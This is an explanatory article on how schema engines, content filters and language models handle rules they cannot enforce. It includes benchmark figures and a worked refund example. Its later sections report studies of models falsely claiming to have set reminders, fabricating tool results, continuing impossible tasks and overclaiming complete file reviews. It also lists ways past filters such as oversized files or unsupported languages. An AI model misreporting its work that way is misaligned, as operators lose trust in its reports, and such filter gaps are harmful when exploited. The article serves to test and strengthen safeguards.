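XGrammar accepted 690 schemas and produced compliant output for 280 of them. OpenAI accepted 90 and complied with all 90. A developer who assumed that output would comply with any accepted schema would have been right every time with OpenAI, but only about 41% of the time with XGrammar. XGrammar still gave its users about three times as many usable outputs. If they checked each output, they were better off than OpenAI's users, who would have had to rewrite the 910 schemas it rejected.

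These figures are weaker evidence about ignored keywords than they look. The open-source engines ran with a small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, while OpenAI's engine ran with an OpenAI model, which may have complied with the schemas more often even without enforcement. Geng and colleagues stopped any compilation or generation after 40 seconds. Timeouts during generation caused most of Outlines' failures, and a developer whose request times out knows that something is wrong. Some other failures will have been ordinary bugs in keywords that the engine did support. Geng and colleagues also have a stake in the result, because several work at Microsoft, which develops Guidance, and one, Michał Moskal, is the listed author of its masking library.

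The test suite avoids the first two problems because it feeds fixed examples to the mask and needs no model. It supports the main finding better than the GitHub Hard figures do, namely that an engine that refuses few schemas may be leaving many of their rules unenforced.

### What engines do with unsupported keywords now

Guidance is built on a library called llguidance, which has been widely adopted since the benchmark. Moskal's *Low-level Guidance (llguidance)* lists integrations with the model servers vLLM and SGLang, with llama.cpp, and with Chromium, the code base of the Chrome browser. OpenAI adopted llguidance for structured output in May 2025, four months after the benchmark came out, so the OpenAI figures above describe an earlier system. llguidance can be strict or lenient about unsupported keywords, so its adoption doesn't show how OpenAI now handles them.

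The llguidance library is strict by default. According to llama.cpp's guide to the library, an unsupported schema produces an error message and "no keywords are silently ignored". Version 1.5.0 has a `lenient` option, which is off unless set. With the option on, the library replaces an unsupported `oneOf` with `anyOf`, which requires at least one match instead of exactly one, and adds a warning. It also drops some limits on the number of properties in an object, again with a warning. This is close to the Warn setting for unknown fields in Kubernetes.

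Substituting `anyOf` for `oneOf` is often harmless. If one alternative requires a string and the other a number, no value can match both, so the two keywords permit the same data. Geng and colleagues found `oneOf` in 1,437 schemas and listed no engine that supported it, so refusing every schema that uses it would block many schemas, often needlessly. Dropping a limit on the number of properties can't be justified in the same way, because the limit is then not enforced at all.

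A schema can also turn on leniency through a field named `x-guidance`. The function that reads this field replaces the options the application chose with those in the schema. The risk is small, because anyone who can edit the schema could delete the restriction anyway. The library rejects unknown names inside `x-guidance`, so a misspelt option there produces an error.

Whether an error in a strict library stops generation depends on the program that calls the library. vLLM raises an error if llguidance cannot compile a schema. If the library fails later, while the model is writing, the mask permits only the token that ends the output, which will often leave an object that the receiving software cannot read. llama.cpp, by contrast, sends errors to its error log "and generation continues", according to the guide's section on error handling.

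Wrappers can also be out of date. vLLM's check for schema features that llguidance lacks still lists `patternProperties`, which llguidance 1.5.0 has code to enforce. The Guidance documentation is also outdated, describing bounds on numbers as something that "cannot really be supported", although llguidance turns them into patterns like the one for refunds. A developer who believed the documentation would leave out a limit that the engine could have applied.

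llama.cpp uses llguidance only if somebody builds the program with that option. Otherwise it converts schemas itself, and llama.cpp's *GBNF Guide* describes the result as covering a subset of JSON Schema. The two routes differ in one default that matters for safety. JSON Schema permits extra properties unless the author forbids them, and llguidance follows it, but llama.cpp's own converter forbids them. The refund schema above does not mention extra properties. After a switch to llguidance, the model could add a field such as `"approved_by"` to the refund object, though nobody had edited the schema.

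### A competitor's tests

The most detailed recent figures on XGrammar come from .txt, a company that sells a competing engine called dotjson. According to .txt's documentation, a dotjson request fails if the schema contains an unsupported keyword, and the error names the keyword.

.txt's *JSON Schema Structured Generation Comparison* (2026) tests the two engines one keyword at a time. It rates XGrammar 0.1.29 as supporting 27 keywords and behaviours, refusing one and getting 31 wrong, and dotjson as supporting 43, partly supporting one, refusing 14 and getting one wrong. XGrammar dropped some restrictions without raising an error. It accepted the number 11 with `multipleOf` set to 5, the list `[1, 1]` under `uniqueItems`, and a string under a rule that forbade strings.

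But the count of 31 overstates how many did, because .txt gives the same rating to an engine that blocks valid data. For example, XGrammar blocked −12 under a rule requiring an integer of at least −13. With `exclusiveMaximum` set to 5.3, it wrongly let 5.3 through and wrongly blocked −0.3. The one fault in dotjson is that it replaces `oneOf` with `anyOf`, which .txt defends as what users often want and lets them turn off.

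Picard's *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, written for .txt, compares whole token masks from three engines. Picard follows one valid text through each of 5,047 schemas from JSONSchemaBench and looks for tokens that some engines allow and others block. He then lets an engine that allowed the token finish the text and checks the result with a validator.

| Engine | Schemas refused | Tokens wrongly allowed | Tokens wrongly blocked |
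|---|---|---|---|
| dotjson 0.0.49 | 403 | 0 | 0 |
| llguidance 1.6.1 | 424 | 429 | 1,470,773 |
| XGrammar 0.1.32 | 38 | 3,417,108 | 90,877 |

The zeros for dotjson are somewhat suspect. Picard first set aside 3,364,811 disagreements as intentional features of dotjson, such as a narrower definition of a valid email address, and .txt decided which ones qualified. Picard set aside even more for each of the other two engines. The large totals also exaggerate the problem, because one faulty rule can affect thousands of tokens at a single position. The method cannot find a mistake that all three engines share.

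Picard's results for XGrammar nevertheless agree with the older benchmark. In both, XGrammar refuses few schemas and lets through a lot of forbidden output. Both sets of tests come from XGrammar's competitors, but .txt publishes the schemas and inputs for its keyword tests, so anyone can repeat them.

Blocking valid tokens can also make a model's answers worse. Picard tested Qwen3-14B on a set of tool-calling tasks, and it scored 78.2% with no engine, 75.3% with llguidance, 75.8% with XGrammar and 80.2% with dotjson. The ranking again favours the vendor's own engine, dotjson, but the mechanism is plausible. If the mask removes the correct token that the model was about to choose, the model has to write something else. An engine that fails closed on one token at a time can therefore produce a valid object containing a worse answer, and the developer gets no error. An engine can avoid this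 by refusing the schema at the start.

### When the whole schema goes missing

An engine that enforces every keyword in a schema still enforces nothing if the schema is empty. llama.cpp's server reads the schema from a field in each request. The change *match OAI structured output response* made the server substitute an empty object, which as a schema accepts any JSON, when it found no schema where it expected one. A developer who put the refund schema under the wrong name could thus have requested structured output and received JSON with any content. A strict engine could not have detected the error, because the server had replaced a missing policy with a valid policy that had no rules.

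The server could have distinguished the two cases, because llama.cpp accepts a separate request type for plain JSON, which developers can use when they want no restrictions. When a request asks for a schema and the schema is missing, returning an error is better, and the developer would see it on the first test.

A later fault in llama.cpp had a similar effect. llama.cpp has special code for formatting conversations with LFM2, a family of models from Liquid AI. That code built a grammar only for tool calls and silently ignored a schema in the response format field, according to NewReleases' *fix LFM2/LFM2.5 ignoring json_schema*. The same schema could work with one model and do nothing with another on the same server.

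### When a lenient engine is good enough

The argument for leniency is that the model usually follows the schema anyway, and a validator can catch the cases where it does not. Geng and colleagues partly agree, calling under-constraining "a legitimate strategy" if developers implement it carefully and are open about it. Without an engine, the small Llama model complied with 90% of the schemas in their set of short function calls. An engine that enforced most of the rules and left the rest to the model would suit that work well. On GitHub Hard, the same model complied with only 13%. Larger and newer models should do much better, but the comparison shows that the argument depends heavily on the schema.

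Whether a model follows a rule that the engine drops also depends on whether the model has seen the rule. Geng and colleagues put the schema in the prompt. llama.cpp does not do this for a schema in the response format field, according to its *document that JSON Schema is not available to model when using response_format*. Liquid AI's *structured output*, a guide for people who run its models on llama.cpp, advises describing the fields in the system prompt, because the grammar limits the tokens but gives the model no description of what to produce. If the engine drops `maximum` and the prompt does not mention 500 dollars, nothing limits the amount to 500 dollars.

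LlamaIndex's *schema restrictions*, which covers a service for extracting data from documents, suggests two remedies for rules that its schemas do not support. Users can write the restriction into the field's description or check it in a later step. A restriction in the description is only a request to the model, not an enforced limit. That is fine for a date format but much weaker for a refund limit, because a customer may try to talk the model into exceeding it, and the model's record on ordinary requests is little evidence of how it will respond to that pressure.

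Validating the output afterwards is a proper safeguard only if the validator supports the keyword that the engine skipped. The validator may need configuring, since Python's jsonschema library, for instance, does not check formats such as dates and email addresses unless the developer turns those checks on. Validation also has to finish before anything acts on the output, because a check that runs after a refund has gone out can only record the mistake.

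Validation will not catch a misspelt keyword, because a validator that follows the standard ignores `maximun`, just as the engine does, and passes a refund of 5,000 dollars. The developer can catch the error by checking the schema itself against a stricter meta-schema (a schema for schemas) that forbids unknown names. Dusseault and colleagues mention unusually strict checks of this kind for use during development and testing, when the developer can fix the spelling.

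Developers also have to decide what to do when the output fails, and they usually ask the model again. If each attempt complies with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. For the schemas XGrammar accepted in the function-call set, *p* was 0.93, so three attempts would all fail about 3 times in 10,000. On GitHub Hard, *p* was 0.41, and three attempts would all fail about one time in five. The real failure rates would probably be higher, because a model that fails on a schema once is likely to fail on it again. For an agent that has to answer a customer within seconds, an engine that refused the schema during development would have caused less trouble.

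Refusal does not always enforce the restriction either. A developer whose engine rejects `maximum` may delete the line, leaving the same mask that a lenient engine would have built. But the developer now knows that the engine will not cap refunds at 500 dollars, and can add the check to the payment software, where it also covers refunds that arrive by other routes.

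## Content filters and written moderation policies

A schema controls the form of a model's output but not its subject. To enforce rules about subject, such as a ban on threats or medical advice, operators use a content filter. This is a separate program that reads the user's message, the model's answer or both, and blocks what the rules forbid. A fixed-category filter has built-in categories, and the operator chooses how strictly to apply each one. A policy-reading filter is a language model that checks each message against a policy the operator has written in ordinary prose.

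A fixed-category filter can return an error if an operator asks for a category that isn't on its list. A filter that reads a written policy has no such list, so it accepts any text as a policy and returns a verdict even if part of the text has no clear meaning.

### Valid and invalid filter settings

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, sorts text into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates its severity on four levels. It returns an error when a filter policy is invalid. In *Your request contains invalid content filter policy. Please provide a valid policy*, Khazraie Zamanpour (2026) reported that every model had started returning this error one afternoon and asked what had changed. The message did not identify the faulty part of the policy. Model Armor, Google Cloud's filtering service, uses templates that list the filters to run. A request fails if its template does not exist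 in the region that handles it, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*.

Some valid settings have no effect. In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, an operator can add a groundedness control, which flags answers that the source documents don't support. The control works on a model, but Microsoft warns that it will not take effect if the operator applies the same set of controls to an agent. The agent's controls also entirely replace those of its underlying model, so Foundry doesn't scan tool calls for violence unless the agent's own controls cover it.

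A setting's description can mislead the operator too. Foundry's `Low` threshold flags content of low severity and above, so it blocks the most, while `High` flags only the most severe content. But Microsoft labels `Low` "least restrictive" and `High` "most restrictive". An operator who trusted these labels and wanted the strictest filter would choose `High`, the weakest of the three thresholds, and no validator could detect the mistake.

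Google's floor settings have a similar problem. Google Cloud describes them as a minimum baseline for all of a project's requests, but a developer can override them for any request by attaching a weaker template. The command that turns on floor settings for Google's agent platform also sets them to inspect messages without blocking them, unless the operator changes the mode. Since October 2026, an organization can require every new or updated template to include certain filters, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*.

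A filter can also detect a violation that other software then ignores. Kong's gateway, a program that passes requests between applications and models, has a plugin that acts on Model Armor's results. According to Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, the plugin used to ignore results from any filter type it did not recognise. If an operator had turned on a new type of Google filter, Kong would have let through the messages that filter caught. From version 3.14 the plugin blocks a request when the results include an unrecognised type, so the operator will notice the version skew and have to remove that type from the template or wait for Kong to support it.

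### When a filter cannot check a message

Invalid settings usually stop a request, but a filter that breaks while the service is running often does not:

| Fault | What happens | How the operator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Azure's filter is down or too slow | Azure returns the answer unfiltered | An error object in the response |
| Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or is absent from the region | Google's agent platform continues without screening | Logs |
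| Text or a file exceeds 4 MB | Model Armor skips it | Measure the content before sending it |
| The language is unsupported on Amazon Bedrock | The guardrail is ineffective | Test that language before launch |

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, an unfiltered Azure response still has the status code 200, which normally means success. The only sign of trouble is an `error` object inside `content_filter_results`, with the message "The contents are not filtered". A program that looks only at the status code, or at the field that reports a blocked answer, will pass the text to the user. Microsoft therefore advises developers to check for the error object:

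```python
results = choice.get("content_filter_results") or {}
if "error" in results:
    withhold(choice)
```

This check depends on the exact name of a field. Microsoft's October 2024 page *Content filtering* describes the same fault but calls the field `content_filter_result`, without the final s. Microsoft may have renamed the field or made a mistake in the documentation. Either way, a program that looks for the wrong name finds no error and delivers the unfiltered answer. A safer program would require evidence that the filter ran. According to the same page, newer versions of Azure's interface return a result for each category with every response, so a program that uses them can withhold any answer that arrives without those results.

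Google's agent platform gives an application less information. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that a successful answer with no block signal does not prove that screening ran, and advises operators to track skipped checks in the logs. An application that calls Model Armor directly gets more information, because the response contains two fields. One reports whether any filter found a match, and Google Cloud defines "no match" as meaning that the input passed all filters. The other reports whether all, some or none of the filters ran. The application has to read both, because the match field has only two values and presumably reports no match if every filter fails.

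Users can cause some of these failures on purpose, for example by making a file larger than 4 MB. Google Cloud also limits link scanning to the first 256 web addresses in a message, so an attacker could put a malicious link after 256 harmless ones. LiteLLM, another gateway, blocks documents it can't submit to Model Armor, including oversized files and data that fails to decode. If an operator sets `fail_on_error: false`, these documents pass through unscanned.

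Unsupported languages are harder to handle, because the filter may run normally and miss most violations. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* states that guardrails "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported". Bedrock's Classic tier covers only English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier covers more than 60 languages, but coverage depends on the rule. An operator can ban a topic in Hausa or Zulu, but the general filters for harmful content support neither language. Bedrock's filter for specific words supports only English, French and Spanish, so an operator's list of banned German words may do nothing. Microsoft's 2024 page lists eight languages in which the company trained and tested its main filters, and Google lists nine for its filters. Both companies warn that quality may vary in other languages.

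Until February 2026, Model Armor did not screen a request if the application's language label differed from the language Model Armor detected, even if it supported the detected language. A French message labelled as English therefore went unchecked. Model Armor now uses the label and screens the message, though perhaps less accurately.

Bedrock's guardrails also depend on which endpoint an application calls. They work on `bedrock-runtime`, but according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, `bedrock-mantle` doesn't support them. An operator who moves an application there needs another filter.

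Google handles outdated filters better. An operator can pin a template to one version of Model Armor's filters, and Google retires old versions after a notice period. Before Google retires a version, warnings in Model Armor's responses give the operator time to test the replacement. According to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*, Model Armor runs the current stable version for any template still pinned to a retired one, so the operator loses the exact behaviour they chose but keeps a working filter.

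### Accuracy on unfamiliar policies

A policy-reading filter lets an operator write rules that no provider anticipated. OpenAI released two such models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and a smaller 20b version. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each test gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, a much larger general model, and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal moderation model. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better than a model that reasons from the written policy.

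Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested rules of increasing difficulty. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations, with about 20 rules per policy, and asked ten general models and five guard models (models built for filtering) which rules each conversation broke. An answer counted only if it listed exactly the right rules. The best model, GPT-5.5, got these results:

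| Policy | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Rules that stand alone | 54.0% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 35.3% |
| The same structure, rewritten in invented terms that the policy defines | 12.9% |

The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. A model that judged each of 20 rules independently with 97% accuracy would get the whole list right about 54% of the time. Working backward from the results on the hardest policies gives about 90% accuracy per rule. But many of the rules are distractors that the conversation does not break, and a model can judge those correctly without being good at finding violations.

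The fall from 35.3% to 12.9% is more informative, because the vocabulary changed while the underlying structure of the rules stayed the same. The policy defined every invented term, so an operator who writes a policy in company jargon should expect more mistakes even after defining the jargon. Newer models may do better, but the operator loses nothing by using plain words.

A guard model can also be less accurate on other policies than on its developer's own test. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on policies of one to 100 rules. Their training data included pairs of examples in which changing the policy or the agent's behaviour changed the correct verdict. Their four-billion-parameter model was right 89.30% of the time on their own test set but only 71.82% on DynaBench, a set of custom policies from other researchers.

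### Does the verdict depend on the rule?

A filter can give the right verdict without using the policy. For instance, its training may make it block insults whether or not the policy bans them. To test for this, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy and ran the filter again in *LPG*. The correct verdict became "safe", because nothing left in the policy forbade the conversation. They also shuffled the order of the rules, which should not change the verdict.

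| Model | Verdict became "safe" after deletion | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.60% | 72.83% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 77.25% | 77.68% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.65% | 74.23% |

DynaGuard-8B, the only one of the three filters built for custom policies, had the best accuracy in the original order but the worst result after deletion, when it still blocked the conversation in most cases. An operator who compared only the accuracy figures would have chosen the filter that depended least on the operator's rules. Li and colleagues were introducing a competing filter, so they had an interest in this result, but anyone with a labelled test set can repeat the method. Anyone repeating it should also record the verdict under the full policy, because a filter that rarely flags anything will also return "safe" after the deletion.

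In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) changed the wording of a policy instead. Their judges were language models that read a record of an agent's actions and answered "safe" or "unsafe". Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges did respond to the policy. But some edits that kept the meaning also changed verdicts. Moving the exceptions to the front changed 9.1 percentage points more of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts than repeating the same prompt did. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such excess.

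Softening "must not" to "should avoid" changes a rule's meaning, but it changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts only one percentage point more often than repeating the same prompt did. An operator who relaxed a rule this way might find the filter as strict as before.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to images. It scores whether a filter changes its decision when a new policy requires a different answer for the same image. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. Only systems with the policy in the prompt could be steered at all, and even in those, explicit definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. An explanation that cites a clause is therefore weak evidence that the clause affected the decision.

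These tests don't cover rules that are too vague to apply. Zhang and colleagues defined their invented terms, and where their rules conflicted, the policy's exceptions settled which one applied. Weng and colleagues included cases on which human labels differed, but their judges could answer only "safe" or "unsafe", and the paper lists abstention as something the method doesn't measure. A filter with only two possible answers can't report that a term is undefined. Because gpt-oss-safeguard supports structured output, a developer could add a third answer, `rule_unclear`. The developer would then have to test it with a deliberately meaningless clause, since a model may still return a confident verdict, and with clear rules, in case the model returns `rule_unclear` when a case is merely difficult.

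### Testing a clause with an undefined term

Suppose a second-hand marketplace uses a policy-reading filter with three rules:

1. Do not allow threats or insults.
2. Do not allow listings for weapons.
3. Do not allow listings for Category R goods.

The staff use "Category R" for used child car seats and used cycle helmets, because a buyer can't see whether a crash has damaged them. The definition is in a staff handbook but not in the policy. The filter still accepts the policy and gives a verdict on every listing.

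To find out whether the third rule does anything, the operator labels 40 listings. Ten offer used car seats or helmets and break only that rule. Ten break one of the other rules. Ten are near misses, such as new helmets and car seats for dolls, and the last ten are ordinary listings. The operator runs the filter with the policy as written, then without the third rule, then with the definition added. The results might look like this (the counts are hypothetical):

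| Listings | Flagged with the undefined term | Flagged without the rule | Flagged with the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 that break only rule 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 that break rule 1 or 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 near misses | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 ordinary listings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effect of the rule is the share of the first group that the filter flags with the rule minus the share it flags without it. With the undefined term, the effect is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the rule is in the written policy but not in the effective one. With the definition, the effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The one listing that the filter flagged in every run might mention a crash, which the model could treat as dangerous without any rule. An operator who tested only that listing would have concluded that the rule worked.

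An ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the fault. If 10 of every 1,000 real listings break only rule 3, missing nine of them lowers overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. The test set needs listings that break only that rule, even if they are rare in practice.

Ten cases are enough to detect a rule with no effect, but not to measure a weak one. If a rule changed the verdict on 30% of the cases it should catch, the chance of seeing no change in ten independent cases would be 0.7^10, or about 3%. If it changed only 10%, that chance would be about 35%. The operator should also repeat each run and compare the verdicts listing by listing, because models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt.

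The filter might instead assign its own meaning to the undefined term. If it treated "Category R" as "restricted goods", it might flag kitchen knives and cough medicine. The rule would then have the wrong effect, which the harmless listings would reveal. In either case, the best fix is probably to replace the jargon with "used child car seats and used cycle helmets" and run the test again. Retesting is necessary because *Policy Over Purpose* found that a definition can change a model's explanation without changing its decision.

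The operator can do all this before the policy goes live, and hold the policy back until the person who wrote rule 3 has fixed it.

### What to do when the filter is down

Suppose a general chatbot receives 10,000 messages during a ten-minute filter outage, and the filter would normally have blocked ten of them. Blocking everything would leave 9,990 harmless messages unanswered. Letting everything through would expose the model to the ten messages, though it would probably refuse some of them because of its training. For a chatbot that only writes text, I expect most operators to accept that risk for a few minutes, which is reasonable if they check the conversations afterwards. OpenAI already runs its internal moderation model after the fact in some circumstances, to avoid delaying answers while keeping the ability to intervene.

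That reasoning does not apply to failures the sender can cause. An outage affects whoever is using the chatbot, most of whom mean no harm, but an attacker can deliberately send an oversized file or data that won't decode. If the operator lets those through, the filter stops only people who don't try to avoid it. Blocking them does little harm, because the sender can usually submit a smaller or valid file. LiteLLM's default is therefore right even for a general chatbot.

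For a high-risk use, the operator should also block during a filter outage. Suppose an agent reads customers' emails and can issue refunds, and a filter checks those emails for hidden instructions. One missed email could send money to a thief, and checking afterwards would not recover it. During an outage, the agent can still answer questions about opening hours while the operator's software holds every refund until the filter is working again. Claude Code likewise refuses only the affected commands when its sandbox fails to initialise.

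Blocking can itself be dangerous. If a chatbot for people in distress returns only an error message, someone may not get the help they were looking for. The operator should still withhold unfiltered answers, but replace them with a prepared message that gives a helpline number, or pass the conversation to a person.

Azure and Google's agent platform let requests through when their filters fail, which suits a general chatbot. Operators with high-risk uses have to add stricter checks themselves. On Azure, this means checking every response for evidence that the filter ran. On Google's platform, a log entry may come too late to stop an agent from issuing a refund, so the operator would do better to call Model Armor directly and wait for a complete result before the agent acts.

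## What language models do with instructions they cannot carry out

A content filter that reads a written policy returns a verdict even when one of the rules has no clear meaning. The model that writes the answers treats its system prompt in much the same way. Software joins the system prompt, the user's message and any tool descriptions into one sequence of tokens for the model to continue. No step compares the operator's rules with a list of rules the model supports. The software may reject a malformed tool description, but it does not check whether a rule needs a tool that nobody has described. A request with such a rule returns a normal-looking answer instead of an error.

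*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues for moving an agent's workflow out of the prompt and into ordinary program code. It calls compliance with a prompt rule "a probabilistic outcome", meaning that the model may follow the rule in one conversation and skip it in the next.

Because a language model doesn't rely on a parser, a missing letter that would stop a container runtime from recognizing a setting will rarely confuse it. The model can usually tell from the wording whether a rule forbids, permits or requires something. It can also ignore a rule, or warn about it or reject it in plain words. But it can write that it carried out a rule when it did not, which a settings parser normally can't do.

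Suppose a phone company gives its support assistant these rules, along with 200 others:

1. Apply tier 3 handling to billing disputes.
2. After 6 p.m., tell customers that the phone line is closed.
3. Write every cancellation request to the audit log.
4. Quote the relevant contract clause in full.
5. Keep every answer under 50 words.

| Kind of failure | Where it arises | What the model lacks |
|---|---|---|
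| Undefined term | "tier 3 handling" in rule 1 | A definition |
| Condition it cannot observe | "After 6 p.m." in rule 2 | The current time |
| Missing power | The audit log in rule 3 | A tool that writes to the log |
| Conflict | Rules 4 and 5, if the clause is long | An order of priority |
| Too many instructions | The whole prompt | Nothing that the operator can point to |

Rule 1 contains an unrecognised directive, and rules 2 and 3 are unenforceable. The other two failures can occur even if the model understands every rule and could follow each one individually.

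### Undefined terms

The closest experiments to the "tier 3" case use questions that lack a necessary fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question asks for a dog's dose of a drug prescribed at 5 milligrams per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. A good response asks for the weight or explains that the dose depends on it. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics problems.

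In a test of 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, even the best ones often answered when they should have abstained. Larger versions of Llama did hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. These two models often invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but don't include this in their answers.

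These models are all old now, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. A wrong answer to one of these questions is also easier to notice than a misread operator's rule. A user who reads a confident dose for a dog of unknown weight might spot the mistake. But if the phone company's assistant guesses that "tier 3 handling" means an apology and an offer to escalate, both the customer and a manager who samples the conversations see ordinary service.

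The deletion test for content filters also works here. The operator can run the same billing disputes with and without rule 1. If the answers differ, the operator can read them to see how the model interpreted the term.

### Missing clocks and tools

A model has no clock of its own. The company can fix rule 2 by having its software put the current time in every request, since a time inserted only at the start of a long conversation will be wrong by the end. Alternatively, the software can wait until after 6 p.m. to add the sentence about the phone line, which is safer because the model doesn't need to compare times.

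A model also does nothing between messages. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that promise a later action, such as a reminder tomorrow, that nothing in their set-up can carry out. The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and things to remember next time. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered each request in several set-ups, some with a scheduling, memory or ticketing tool and some without. Every system prompt included the current time, so the experiment tested only whether models knew that they would not run later.

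With no tools and no information about their limits, the open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses. Most of these failures were promises, but in 8.7% of all responses the model reported having done something, such as setting a reminder. The true failure rate is probably somewhat lower, because the automatic checker flagged some replies that human annotators considered honest, but Tang and colleagues put it at no less than 31.5%. They wrote about half of the requests from templates, and the models failed less often (26.2%) on real voice-assistant commands.

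They then tried three remedies. The first stated the facts in the system prompt, such as that the model runs only when the user sends a message. The second instructed the model to call the right tool or decline. The third ran the checker on each reply and had the model rewrite any that failed.

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals, with a scheduler |
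|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Instruct the model to call a tool or decline | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

The last row probably overstates how well the method works, because the same checker that selected replies for rewriting also scored the results. Rewriting also leaves the model's tool calls unchanged. A customer who wanted a reminder learns that there isn't one, even though the model could have set it with its scheduler.

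A newer and larger model did much better. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of responses when it had no tools, and it never falsely reported completing an action in 5,860 responses. It also judged all the responses, including its own, which calls for some caution, but bias in the judging is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Operators who run small models to save money should expect more empty promises.

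Agents can also continue a task after losing a tool they need. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) had three strong models solve tasks from four existing benchmarks. The researchers then removed the tools that appeared in every successful attempt, which produced 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. People checked 283 of these and confirmed that about 94% were impossible. Nine models then had to judge before starting whether each task was feasible, and stop if it was not.

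GPT-5.5 wrongly continued in 23.5% of cases where it could not carry out the instructions, GPT-OSS-120B in 24.3%, and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. On one benchmark of long customer-service conversations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly continued 99.1% of the time. These rates would presumably be higher if the operator didn't ask for a feasibility check. But a model could also score well by stopping too readily, and the two models best at stopping completed the fewest ordinary tasks, about half of them. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6% to 17.5%.

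*AgentAbstain* (2026) gives examples of models continuing when they could not carry out their instructions. In one case, the instructions required a verification tool, and Gemini 3 Flash made up results without calling any tool. In another, a model silently used an unsuitable tool in place of a missing one. A third model told the user that its word-counting tool was missing, then completed the later steps anyway. Such a warning is useful only if the user can still stop the later steps.

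### False reports of compliance

When a tool breaks, the model usually receives an error message. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested whether models report these failures. They wrote 100 tasks in which a tool visibly fails, such as a missing attachment or a test program that crashes, and collected 3,600 responses from six models. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of responses claimed a success the model had no evidence for. Adding an instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%. Requiring four labelled fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced it to 0.8%.

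The average combines very different rates for different prompts. For the first three models tested, the false-success rate was 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers and near zero when the user asked neutrally. An operator who tests only with neutral questions could therefore miss the problem. Every task in the experiment involved a failure, so the results don't show whether the four fields would make a model understate work that succeeded.

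A missing audit log is harder for the model to report than a broken one, because no tool call fails and no error message arrives. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents report a failure honestly when they are told of it, and that most fabrication happens when they have to infer it. If the phone company can't provide a log yet, it could describe a logging tool that always returns the message "audit log unavailable", so that the assistant has an explicit failure to report.

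Agents also misreport work they were able to do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review tasks, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's context window, and the prompts asked the agent to report how it had scoped the review. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results.

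Even by that lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent's final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 3 of 78. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything, though reading every file isn't always the best way to find a fault.

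Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, found a similar pattern in older models that had to follow a procedure. Six models were told to open files one at a time, but they did not do so in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times and then bypassed it. Compliance was 97% when the task was to keep an audit trail, so the phone company's rule 3 might work well once the tool exists. Removing the tools that let a model delegate the reading raised compliance from 0% to 75%. This suggests that an operator who wants to prevent a shortcut should remove it instead of forbidding it.

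Nine people who read only the models' written answers failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Shin also offers a mathematical proof that nobody can detect the gap from text alone. But the theorem behind it shows only that a reader can't extract more information about the model's actions than the text contains. The text could still contain some, so the experiment is the stronger evidence.

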